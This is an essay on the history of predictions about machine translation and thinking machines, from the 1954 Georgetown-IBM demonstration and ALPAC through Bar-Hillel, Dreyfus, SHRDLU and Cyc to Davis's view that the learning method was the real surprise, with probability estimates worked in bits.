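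Léon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind the project, predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence", between 1957 and 1959, electronic translation might well be a reality in important functional areas of several languages. He warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other, and he called the demonstration "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. But he estimated that about a hundred rules might be enough for scientific and technical literature in general. Ubell (1954), reporting on the event, wrote that Dostert expected it to take another three to five years to build machines that would read printed Russian without punched cards.

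In a *New York Times* report reprinted in *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954* (Hutchins, 1994), Cuthbert Hurd of IBM promised a computer designed for translation within three to five years. The Georgetown scholars expected to finish the linguistic part by then. Newspapers were less careful than Dostert about the limits. The *Christian Science Monitor* predicted that a number of electronic "brains" would be translating all languages within a few years. A headline in Toronto's *Globe and Mail*, listed in the press archive *Georgetown-IBM experiment*, read "Electronic translations possible in five years".

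In *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, Hutchins (2004) finds that the program was extremely narrow. No Russian word had more than two English equivalents, and the sentences included no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses. The researchers had fitted many of the dictionary entries and codes to the sentences in the demonstration, especially the ones about politics and law that reporters liked best. When Georgetown received money for a full project in 1956, its researchers examined the coding for a few months and then dropped it.

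The demonstration is good evidence of what newspaper readers expected in 1954. It is weaker evidence about informed opinion, because other research groups were dismissive and Dostert was trying to attract funding. He succeeded, and American agencies supported the field generously until a critical official report in 1966.

### Machines that "think", "learn" and "create"

Herbert Simon, an American economist and pioneer of AI, made the boldest claims of the decade with his colleague Allen Newell. In an address to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, Simon said that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". He and Newell published the address as a joint paper, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that these abilities would increase rapidly until, in a "visible future", machines could handle the same range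 of problems as the human mind. Within ten years, they expected a computer to be the world chess champion and a computer to write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.

If machines could already create in 1957, later machines with original ideas could hardly be a surprise. Simon and Newell's main evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program they had written with J. C. Shaw. According to *Turing's Prophecy* (Kurzweil, 2001), it found proofs for 38 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics. It found half of them in under a minute each. This was impressive for the 1950s, but mathematicians had already stated and proved these theorems, so the program could add at most a different proof, and "create" overstates that under the definition of original thought used here.

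The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in print to Simon and Newell's predictions. In *Letter to the Editor*, Simon and Newell (1958) summarized him as saying that the predictions were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codes, considered separately whether and when somebody would build a really useful artificial brain. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes a report that Good wrote in 1959. Good thought it "odds on" that somebody would build one within a hundred years. If so, he guessed it would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989.

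In 1962 Good proposed a route as well. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the cost, they could then build one equivalent to a human baby, educate it, and ask it to design a better machine. He guessed that this would happen in 1978 and cost around 500 million dollars, give or take a factor of ten. By 1965 he thought it more probable than not that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, would be built within the twentieth century. In 1970 he estimated the date as about 1994, plus or minus ten years. The machines he was predicting differ a little, but over eleven years his central date became about fifteen years later.

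Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, wrote in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 then and died in 2016. In 1967 he predicted more definitely that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved".

### Two famous quotations

Muehlhauser found that writers often exaggerate how optimistic the early researchers were. One example is Simon's 1960 claim that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in operating earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of problem solving, and in services that depend on meeting people face to face. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have meant a machine with fully general human intelligence.

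This softens the quotation only a little. People can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is even greater in other jobs. Simon's list of surviving jobs is therefore compatible with machines that can do all of them, and he said the machines would be technologically capable of any work. Kurzweil repeats the claim with a deadline of 1985 instead of 1980, so scoring it also depends on which version one uses.

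The other example is much weaker evidence, because Minsky denied making the forecast. In November 1970, *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as promising, in three to eight years, "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". According to the histories that Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky vehemently denied having said this as soon as he saw it in print, and wrote a long rebuttal. He later told an interviewer that the quotation was made up. His denial is more believable because he made it years before the deadline, when the forecast had not yet failed.

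Darrach's reporting was also unreliable in ways that readers can check. He misspelled the robot's name throughout, called Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the robot, which could barely get down a straight corridor, could explore the Moon for months on its own. Apart from the *Life* quotation, Minsky's forecasts are for a generation or a lifetime. They are still optimistic, but it would be wrong to cite him as having expected a human-level machine by 1978.

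### The argument behind the dates

These forecasters differed over dates but relied on much the same argument. In steps, it goes:

1. The brain is a physical system, and thinking is something it does.
2. A computer can reproduce what the brain does, at least closely enough to behave in the same way.
3. Computers become more powerful year after year at the same cost.
4. So a machine will eventually match the brain, including in its use of language and in having ideas.

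Turing took one objection to the first step seriously. He thought the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming, and that if telepathy was real, human bodies might not simply obey physical laws of the known kind. Later research did not confirm that evidence, so the argument is stronger on this point than he believed.

One difficulty for the second step is that the nervous system varies continuously, while a digital computer jumps between separate states. Turing replied with the example of a differential analyser, a machine that calculates with continuously moving parts and gives slightly inexact answers. A digital computer can't predict exactly what value the analyser will give for π. But if the computer picks at random from 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with the middle values more likely, an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. This is a good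 answer if the aim is to match behaviour, but a further argument is needed if the machine must grasp meanings in the inner sense.

The third step allowed people to calculate dates. According to Muehlhauser, a search for forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992 found only three by individuals, two from the roboticist Hans Moravec and one from the AI researcher David Waltz. For all three, they extrapolated computing power to the point where it would equal an estimate of the brain's. Ray Kurzweil made the same kind of calculation in a 1995 talk, the text of which he published in 2001.

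Kurzweil started from the number of neurons in the brain, the average number of connections each has to others, and the number of calculations that each connection performs in a second:

100 billion × 1,000 × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

He expected an ordinary personal computer to match the brain's computing power by 2020. He relied on Moore's law, which he stated as a doubling of both the speed and the density of computer circuits every 18 months. He expected a personal computer to perform 2 billion instructions per second in about 2000. If one instruction counts as one calculation, the brain would be 10⁷ times more powerful than that computer, a gap of 23.3 doublings.

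At one doubling every 18 months, those doublings take 35 years and end in 2035, well after Kurzweil's date. He got an earlier date by assuming that computers built like networks of neurons would gain from speed and density together, which amounts to a doubling every nine months. The same calculation works from his figures for other years:

| Kurzweil's figure for a personal computer | Doublings needed | Brain's power reached, doubling every 18 months | Brain's power reached, doubling every 9 months |
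| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 million instructions per second in 1997 | 26.0 | 2036 | 2016 |
| 2,000 million in 2000 | 23.3 | 2035 | 2017 |
| 100,000 million in 2010 | 17.6 | 2036 | 2023 |

The date depends much more on the rate of growth than on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If Kurzweil's figure for the brain is ten times too low, the date moves only five years later at the slower rate. An error of a factor of 100,000, the width of the range that Turing quoted for the brain's storage, would move it by 25 years. This is the method's strength, because nobody knows the brain's computing power with any accuracy.

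Kurzweil did not claim that hardware alone would be enough. He presented his dates as an imagined history told from the future, as he had in *Machine Intelligence* (Kurzweil, 1991). In the 1991 version, a disputed claim to have passed Turing's test comes at an unstated date before 2020, and a better received claim follows around 2020. In the talk, the two claims come in 2011 and 2021, and a project to scan the whole human brain gives computers human-level intelligence by 2030. He later bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass such a test by 2029.

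### The missing program

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the first three steps. They support the claim that a sufficiently powerful computer could match the brain if it ran the right program, but somebody has to find that program. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, observed in 1961 that a computer can imitate any machine that people can describe exactly and in full detail, but that nobody could describe the brain that way. Two years later he added that even with ten billion suitable circuit elements, "we would, by no means, know how to connect them up".

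People who believe the argument disagree about how much hardware matters, which suggests that the argument doesn't depend on hardware alone. Kurzweil thought Turing must have understood Moore's law implicitly to have come so close with his date. But Turing had written that computers probably didn't need to be any faster. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though doubtful, that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. A 2015 smartphone was about three million times faster. If Turing was right, the delay after 1950 was due almost entirely to the lack of a program, and nobody could have predicted from a graph of computing power when it would end.

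The early forecasters suggested ways of finding the program. Turing wanted to educate a child machine, Good wanted to start with a lizard, and Kurzweil wanted to copy the brain. Each suggestion gives some reason for optimism, since evolution and upbringing produce minds. But the suggestions are closer to research proposals than to methods. Turing couldn't say how the child's program would work, and nobody built today's fluent language models by scanning a human brain.

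### What a late arrival counts for

The early forecasts got their dates wrong. Nobody had good general-purpose electronic translation by 1959, a chess-champion computer by 1967, or Good's ultraintelligent machine by 1978. Defenders of this view reply that a forecaster can be wrong about when something will happen and still be right that it will, in which case only the timing is a surprise.

Good's 1959 forecast fits this view because he estimated the chance of success and the date separately. He put the chance of a really useful artificial brain within a hundred years above 50%, so its arrival at any time before 2059 would carry less than 1 bit of surprisal for him. Suppose he also meant that, if the machine came, there was about a two-thirds chance of its taking between 13 and 30 years, with the rest spread symmetrically in proportional terms on either side. Then an arrival after more than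 60 years, three times his central guess, had a probability of about 0.3%, or 8 bits, so the delay would have surprised him much more than the arrival itself.

A 1972 survey offers some evidence that less famous researchers also held this view. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% later than that (figures rounded). A majority therefore expected them by 2022. The survey didn't measure how confident they were, and Muehlhauser notes that most early publications on AI contain no forecast, so the sceptics may have written less.

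The reply has a weakness, though, because a missed date is also evidence about whether the thing will happen. Suppose a researcher in 1960 is 80% sure that people can build a thinking machine and, if they can, 90% sure that they will have done so by 1990. When 1990 comes without one, she should work out her new probability as

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 29%

If the machine then arrives, her surprise is 1.8 bits instead of the 0.3 bits it would have been in 1960. She could have avoided this increase only by being less sure of the date from the start. Many researchers became more cautious. Muehlhauser finds that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, and that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

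A forecaster can also protect the claim by making the date very vague. When Minsky offered some bets about what the IBM 704 would eventually do, John Pierce of Bell Labs answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" In 1977 John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, said that it would take between five and 500 years. Anyone who believed that had no reason to be surprised by a machine's arrival in any particular decade. But McCarthy also said that the work needed conceptual breakthroughs, and he asked for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first.

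## The view that language and originality were beyond foreseeable machines

McCarthy assumed that the Einsteins he thought AI needed would eventually appear. Other writers argued that no machine they could imagine would hold a real conversation or have an original idea. Anyone who accepted their arguments should have been very surprised when fluent machines arrived. A few of these arguments apply to any machine, but most apply only to programs whose rules people write by hand, a distinction the writers did not always notice.

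### Descartes and the talking machine

In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), the French philosopher René Descartes imagined machines that looked exactly like people, and asked how one could tell them from real people. He could conceive of a machine that spoke in response to what someone did to it, such as asking what you wanted if you touched it in one place and crying out in pain if you touched it in another. But he could not conceive of one that arranged words in different ways to answer the sense of whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. He added that a machine might do some things better than people, but would fail at others and so reveal that it did not act from knowledge.

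Descartes thought human reason was a universal instrument that served in every kind of situation, while each part of a machine was arranged for one particular action. A machine would therefore need a separate arrangement for every situation in life, and he called it "morally impossible" to fit enough of them into one machine. He meant impossible for practical purposes, so he put the probability close to zero but not at zero.

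He was right about machines of that kind. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows

1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰

strings of ten words. If only one string in a trillion makes sense, 10¹⁸ sentences remain, and nobody could build a machine with a separate part for the answer to each. But a computer doesn't need separate parts. The same circuits carry out different instructions, and a few rules can be enough for endlessly many cases, just as the rules of addition cover sums that nobody has ever done before. Turing's general-purpose computer is a universal instrument in this sense, at least for tasks that someone can specify exactly. Descartes's argument therefore fails against computers in general, although it doesn't follow that anyone could specify how to answer whatever people say.

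Descartes proposed a test of behaviour, so later systems can be judged by it. Language models arrange words to answer almost anything that people type, which he thought no machine could do. He also took this ability as evidence of a rational soul, and a defender could abandon the test but still believe in the soul. The argument would then be about inner understanding rather than behaviour, as in the American philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument of 1980.

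### Lovelace on originating things

The English mathematician Ada Lovelace made the classic objection to original machines in 1843, in writing about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She said the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She still thought it might compose elaborate music if somebody could express the relations between musical sounds in a form it could work on. Her objection was about originality in the inner sense, because it gave the credit for even interesting output to whoever wrote the instructions.

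Turing answered Ada Lovelace's objection in 1950. He restated it as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, and replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been hasty in calculating what they would do. He thought the objection wrongly assumed that people who know a fact immediately know everything that follows from it. In a radio talk the next year, he said that if a program did something interesting that its programmers had not anticipated, he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated it.

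Turing was right that people can write every line of a program and have no idea what it will print. But his reply changes the question, because Lovelace wrote about originating things and never mentioned surprise. Either can occur without the other. A thunderstorm can surprise a whole town without originating anything, and a mathematician who proves a new theorem every month no longer surprises her colleagues, though each theorem is original. Turing's own examples are especially weak, because a machine can surprise someone who has added up wrongly just by adding up correctly. It would be more impressive if the machine's output changed someone's mind about something important, but that wouldn't show originality either, since a fossil can do the same.

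Turing was also talking about surprise at what a machine produces, not a forecaster's surprise that the machine exists at all. Someone who confidently expected original machines by 2025 would not be surprised that they exist, but would expect to be surprised by their ideas.

Turing pointed out that Lovelace's remark is weaker against machines that learn, which she had no reason to consider. The people who train a language model write a procedure for learning, and none of them could have written the instructions for fluent conversation. Machines are therefore no longer limited to what we know how to order them to do. This doesn't settle who deserves the credit, since the model learned from texts that other people wrote.

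### "The box was in the pen"

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician who worked on machine translation, made the most influential argument against the prospect of computers mastering language. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he recalled that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on machine translation. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and spent about three million dollars a year. Many of these workers believed that a working system was close because they had solved a large number of problems quickly, but he thought those were the easy problems.

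His main argument is in an appendix to that survey, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960). In his example, a boy called Little John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and most other languages have different words for the two, so a translator has to choose. English readers choose the playpen without noticing. They know roughly how big things are, which no dictionary or grammar records, so they know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen.

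Bar-Hillel aimed the example at Weaver, who had argued that a machine could determine a word's meaning from enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who already know about the things the words refer to. He also described a simple method of the kind Weaver's followers favoured, in which a program takes "pen" to mean a writing pen whenever "inkstand" is nearby. The program correctly interprets "The pen was in the inkstand" but misinterprets "The inkstand was in the pen", which contains the same words.

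When Bar-Hillel put this to his colleagues, they first asked why one couldn't simply give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that the machine would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know infinitely many facts, he argued. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them all. He accepted that a machine might make the same inferences, but nobody had seriously proposed a way to get it to make them when a person would.

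The appeal to infinity is the weakest part of this argument. A program can derive every fact about the chairs from one stored number and the rules of arithmetic. Similarly, if it stored the typical sizes of 10,000 kinds of object, it could work out all roughly 50 million comparisons between them. Macklovitch (1995) points out that the machine would also need to reason about what it means for one object to be inside another, but this seems to require only a few more rules.

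Knowing which facts to use is much harder. Size is enough to interpret the sentence about the pen, but the next sentence might depend on what toy boxes cost or whether children are allowed to have ink. A programmer can write a rule for any example after seeing it, but Bar-Hillel expected the futility of such rules to "show itself in the next example".

He did not know how often such sentences occurred, and admitted that a whole scientific article might not contain one. They mattered because his target was translation as good as an average qualified translator's, with no human checking. Someone would have to check every sentence if the machine mistranslated a few and nobody knew which.

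Bar-Hillel also explained why the field looked closer to success than it was. He imagined a Russian sentence of twenty words with a few tens of thousands of possible English versions. A program that settled sixteen of the words, and left three choices for each of the other four, would reduce this to

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 versions.

This eliminates over 99% of the versions, but much less of the uncertainty. If there were 40,000 equally likely versions at first, the uncertainty has fallen from 15.3 bits to 6.3, so about two fifths of it remains. The words still to be resolved are also the hardest. Bar-Hillel expected the last 20% of the job to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few per cent to remain impossible for ever.

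### How much Bar-Hillel ruled out

Bar-Hillel's boldest claims were that no "existing or imaginable" program would work out that "pen" means a playpen in "The box was in the pen", and that high-quality automatic translation was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". If these were claims about how programs would behave, they were wrong, because language models now routinely resolve ambiguities like the one in the pen sentence. That sentence is poor evidence, because writers have quoted it so often that a model may have learned the answer. But models also handle new sentences that need similar knowledge, including those in a later test called the Winograd Schema Challenge.

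The same survey makes a narrower and much more plausible claim, that machines which cannot learn will never consistently produce high-quality translations. This resembles what he had written before he became so pessimistic. In *Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1953) thought that accurate automatic translation would need storage for trillions of bits, programs that improved greatly by learning, or a combination of the two. This was a remarkably good description of what success would take. A trillion bits is 125 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop today, and modern translation systems do learn.

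Bar-Hillel named the right ingredients in 1953, but he deserves little credit for it because by 1962 he was advising people not to count on them. Bar-Hillel (1962), *The Future of Machine Translation*, describes hopes for learning machines as premature at best and reckless fantasy at worst. It gives the new example of "slow neutrons and protons", where a physicist usually knows whether the protons are slow too, but a machine could only follow an arbitrary rule. He had also warned his colleagues not to overrate statistics, and never to let a machine choose a translation purely because it was more frequent.

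### What the ALPAC committee found

Three American government agencies that paid for research on machine translation, the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, asked for an independent committee, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). It first met in April 1964. Its chairman was John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had questioned Minsky's bets. ALPAC published its conclusions in 1966 as *Language and Machines*.

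The committee first asked whether anyone needed translating machines, and found that the country had more translators than work for them. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. Most scientific papers were in English, and a scientist could learn to read Russian in his own field in 200 hours or less, so the committee suggested that heavy users of translations might do better to learn the language.

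It then examined the machines' output. The American Institutes for Research had tested people on Russian scientific documents in three forms: a normal human translation, the raw output of the US Air Force's system, and that output corrected by a human editor. The results below are relative to the human translation.

| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
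| Physics, edited output | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited output | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

These figures are better than the system's reputation suggests, because readers still understood a good deal of the raw output, though the prose was painful to read. The committee printed extracts from four systems' translations of a Russian article on space biology. One system turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets", and another turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics". The Russian words for "cell" and "tissue" can also mean "cage" and "fabric". This is the same problem of ambiguity as with "pen", although a special dictionary for biology would have fixed it here.

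The cost was also disappointing. Hutchins (2014) says the committee concluded that machine translation was twice as expensive as human translation, but the difference depends on which human translators are used for comparison. The Air Force's system, including editing, cost $36 per thousand Russian words, compared with $40 for the Air Force's staff translators and $33 for outside contractors. The service with 4,000 translators charged only $16 per thousand English words. The machine process was also slow, taking 109 days for an average document.

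ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended funding research on language and computers as a science, without expecting practical translation from it. Pierce later suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year for this research. ALPAC also recommended work on making human translation faster and cheaper, with tools such as specialized glossaries.

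The committee thought rapid success in machine translation very unlikely but said that nobody could rule it out, though people often remember the committee as having declared machine translation impossible. It also quoted Victor Yngve, who led the research at MIT. Yngve wrote that the field had met a "semantic barrier", and he agreed with Bar-Hillel that adequate machine translation would come only when machines could understand what they were translating. Like the optimists, he was convinced that fully automatic translation would be feasible some day, but he thought it "anybody's guess" how soon people would acquire the necessary knowledge.

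The committee's agreement with Bar-Hillel is only partly independent support for him. The year before the committee first met, one of its members, the Harvard computer scientist Anthony Oettinger, had written that he accepted the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique (Oettinger, 1963). Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, adds that Oettinger and another member, David Hays of RAND, were former machine translation researchers who had become disillusioned. He also finds some of the committee's comparisons unfair. For instance, the committee noted that the sentences from the 1954 demonstration read better than the systems' output ten years later, but its designers had built the demonstration to translate just those sentences.

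### What happened to the money

The committee calculated that the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work over ten years. Hutchins puts American spending on translation research alone at nearer $12–13 million, because the committee's total includes computer equipment, a British group, work on other aspects of language and the committee's own costs. He says the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years. *The Future of MT* (Troike, 1976), written a decade after the report, describes a "virtual elimination" of government support.

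The decline had started earlier, however. The projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, Georgetown received no funding after 1963, and Harvard's project ended in 1964. Other projects continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Some of the old systems also stayed in use. According to Troike, scientists at two nuclear research centres who could choose between human and machine translation chose the machine, presumably because they wanted a rough version quickly. He still considered the cuts timely, since researchers had largely exhausted their existing approach.

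Researchers at RAND expressed both pessimism and optimism about machine translation in 1967. Kay told RAND's trustees that April that his colleagues had abandoned it as an immediate goal, partly because they knew too little about the methods it would need (*Computational Linguistics at Rand*, published in 1969). They were instead collecting large files of linguistic data and writing programs to analyse grammar. Also in 1967, Helmer classed automated translation as virtually certain by 2000. Both could be right, because Kay was talking about the next few years and Helmer about the next thirty-three.

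### Dreyfus against rules

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the difficulty with translation extended to intelligence as a whole. RAND published his paper "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" in 1965, a year after its own panels made their forecasts, and he expanded the argument in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He thought researchers were mistaking early successes on easy problems for first steps towards intelligence, as alchemists had mistaken their results for steps towards gold.

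Dreyfus's central argument concerns relevance. Suppose someone asks you to collect Ann from the station at six. It matters that your car is at the garage, but its colour is irrelevant unless somebody has told Ann to look for a red one. A program that works from written rules needs a rule for deciding which facts are relevant. That rule depends on the situation, so the program needs another rule for recognizing the situation, and another for deciding which of its features count. Dreyfus thought this regress had no end. He argued that people escape it because they are already in a situation that matters to them and don't have to assemble it from separate facts.

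He also thought that much of what people know is bodily skill that they can't fully put into words. People understand that a chair is something to sit on, for example, because they get tired and their knees bend. One could try to write this down as facts about fatigue and joints, but each fact would again make sense only to somebody who knew a great deal about living in a human body.

The regress argument fits Bar-Hillel's example well, and it explains why an encyclopedia would not be enough better than an appeal to an infinite number of facts does. But it can't apply to every physical system, because it would then apply to brains, which somehow settle what is relevant without consulting an endless list of rules. Dreyfus accepted this. He was attacking the idea that intelligence consists of following rules about facts, and he did not deny that people might in principle build an artificial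 nervous system, or that a computer might simulate the physical processes in a real one.

Language models support part of Dreyfus's case and count against another part. Nobody wrote rules telling them which facts are relevant to a conversation, so their success does not refute what he said about written rules. But when he later considered artificial neural networks, which learn from examples, he doubted that they would generalize as people do unless they shared human needs and bodies. Language models have no bodies, yet they handle context well in ordinary written conversation, so his doubt now looks too strong as a claim about behaviour in that setting. Someone who takes understanding to be something inner, beyond behaviour, can still hold that a machine without a body doesn't really know what a chair is.

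Chess gives another reason for caution, because it shows that a machine can sometimes do without an ability that people need for the same task. Dreyfus argued that good players see at once which part of the board matters, and he emphasized how badly programs played. He lost to a program called Mac Hack in 1967, and programs later beat the best players mainly by searching enormous numbers of moves.

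### A world made of blocks

SHRDLU, a program that the American computer scientist Terry Winograd finished at MIT around 1970, seemed to answer both Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus. It controlled a simulated robot arm that moved coloured blocks and pyramids on a table, and people typed instructions to it in ordinary English. SHRDLU could work out what "it" referred to, clear smaller objects off a block before picking it up, and explain afterwards why it had moved something.

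SHRDLU could also use facts about its world to settle what a sentence meant. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could mean putting a blue pyramid that is already on a block into the box, or putting the pyramid on a block that is in the box. The grammar allows both readings, so SHRDLU checked where the objects were. This is much like knowing that a toy box doesn't fit into a writing pen, and it refutes Bar-Hillel's claim that no imaginable program could use such knowledge, at least for a world this small.

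The method worked because Winograd had described everything in that world. The program stored the position and size of every object, and nothing could happen on the table that he had not allowed for. Blocks had no price, so the program needed no rule for judging whether price mattered. To talk about children's toys in the same way, it would have needed facts about play, ownership, money and parents, each connected with many others. Nobody managed to extend SHRDLU from blocks to open conversation. Winograd came to doubt the approach, and *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), which he wrote with Fernando Flores, draws on some of the same philosophers as Dreyfus did.

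Researchers failed to extend SHRDLU beyond its small world of blocks, which is good evidence that success in a small domain is a poor guide to success in a large one. The same was true of the 1954 translation demonstration. SHRDLU's failure is weaker evidence that written rules can never be enough, because someone could always argue that nobody had written enough of them.

### Writing down common sense

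In 1984 Douglas Lenat, an American AI researcher, started a project called Cyc. His staff wrote down common knowledge by hand in a formal language that a computer could reason with, for example that people stay dead after they die and that a glass of milk should be carried upright. They divided the knowledge into separate contexts, so that a statement could be true in a novel and false in the real world. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading.

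Bar-Hillel thought this idea hardly deserved discussion, but Cyc shows that he dismissed it too quickly. The project survived for decades, found paying customers, and correctly answered questions that required several steps of reasoning. But Lenat badly underestimated the work involved. In the 1980s he estimated that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules, and it still could not converse fluently after it had accumulated tens of millions of statements, though the two counts may not be quite comparable.

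Cyc is the most direct test of the view that common sense was too large to write down, and the result mostly favours the sceptics. It does not show that machines can't acquire common sense in some other way. In 2000 it was easy to conclude wrongly that no method would work, because nobody had demonstrated a better one than Cyc's.

### Why the two problems looked like one

By the 1980s, researchers half-seriously called problems of this sort AI-complete, meaning that they thought solving one was as hard as building a machine with general human intelligence. They borrowed the term from the theory of computation, in which a problem is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would also provide a fast method for every other problem in a large class called NP. Unlike NP-completeness, AI-completeness has never been proved for any problem, because general human intelligence has no exact definition.

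Translation was a standard example. The meaning of a sentence might depend on any fact, so a perfect translator would need to know about everything. It would also have to reason, guess what the writer intended, and cope with unfamiliar situations. People thought a machine that could do all this could do anything else the human mind can do, including having good ideas. Command of language and original thought therefore seemed to require the same breakthrough.

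This affects how surprising the pair should be. Suppose someone in 1990 gave each of them a 3% chance of arriving by 2025. If they were independent, the chance of both would be

0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009,

which is about 10 bits. If both depended entirely on one breakthrough, the chance of both would still be 3%, or about 5 bits. Once machines could talk, the second person should hardly be surprised to see them think of something new, while the first would still give it only 3%.

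The idea that language is AI-complete is also easier to disprove by testing than most of the arguments above. If a machine translates and converses as well as skilled people do but is much worse than they are at other intellectual work, then language was not AI-complete in the behavioural sense. Bar-Hillel asked only for translations as good as a qualified translator's, and people can judge those even if defenders of the idea object that the machine doesn't truly understand what it translates.

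## The view that the method was the surprise

Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus and Lenat disagreed about whether people could write down enough knowledge for a computer to use language well. The programs that now converse fluently instead got their knowledge by learning to predict enormous amounts of text. Some specialists consider this method the real surprise, because they had expected machines to converse sooner or later but had not expected them to be made this way.

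### Davis on his younger self

*What has surprised me in computer technology* (2022), by Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who works on common-sense reasoning, is the clearest statement of this view. Friends had told Davis that anyone in 1980 or 1990 who heard about the AI systems of 2022 would have been flabbergasted, and would have concluded that they must be close to human intelligence. Davis disagreed. He thought that his younger self would have been impressed, but that a fair account of both the successes and the weird failures would have convinced him that there was a long way to go. He would have been surprised by the method, which was to start from almost nothing and learn from vast quantities of data.

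According to Davis, programs that learned from collections of text began around 1990 to overtake programs that reasoned with symbols, and had decisively won by 2000. He did not anticipate this at all and still finds it extremely counterintuitive. Once he accepted it, most later successes surprised him much less.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that in 1990 a researcher gave a 5% chance that learning from text would overtake written rules. She gave conversing machines a 40% chance of arriving by 2022 if it did, and a 10% chance if it didn't. Her overall chance of conversing machines was

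(0.05 × 0.4) + (0.95 × 0.1) = 11.5%,

so their arrival carried 3.1 bits of surprisal. The success of the method carried 4.3 bits, and after she had absorbed that, the machines themselves added only 1.3.

Davis admits that he twice badly underestimated what machines would achieve. In 2010 he would have bet long odds that no computer could win the quiz show *Jeopardy!* within ten years, and IBM's Watson won in 2011. He also assured everyone he knew that computers had no chance of beating a test called the Winograd Schema Challenge until language researchers "repented" and turned to methods based on written knowledge. In May 2019 the computer scientist Vid Kocijan emailed him that a system had scored 75% on it, and Davis jumped out of his seat.

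These errors count somewhat against his account, because he made them long after he had accepted that learning from text worked. The Winograd error fits his account better than the Watson one, since he expected machines to pass the test eventually and was wrong about which method would succeed. His account also relies on memory. He acknowledges the risk of hindsight, but replies that he remembers plenty of other surprises, such as YouTube, since he told his wife around 1984 that they would not live to see anything like it. But he wrote down no probability for conversing machines in 1980, so nobody can check how likely he thought they were.

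Davis also points out that the recent successes depend on the World Wide Web, and he knows of nobody who foresaw how quickly and completely it would spread. Someone in 1980 who had thought of having computers learn language from text would have had no reason to expect trillions of words in a form computers could read.

### How a language model learns

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before training, a program cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list of perhaps 100,000. "Melted" might be one token, while a rarer word like "playpen" might become "play" and "pen". The model calculates how likely each token on the list is to come next, given the tokens so far. To write, it picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

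Most current models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer is a long series of calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. An operation called attention lets the calculation for one token draw on any earlier token within a set limit, so a word from several pages back can affect the next word the model produces.

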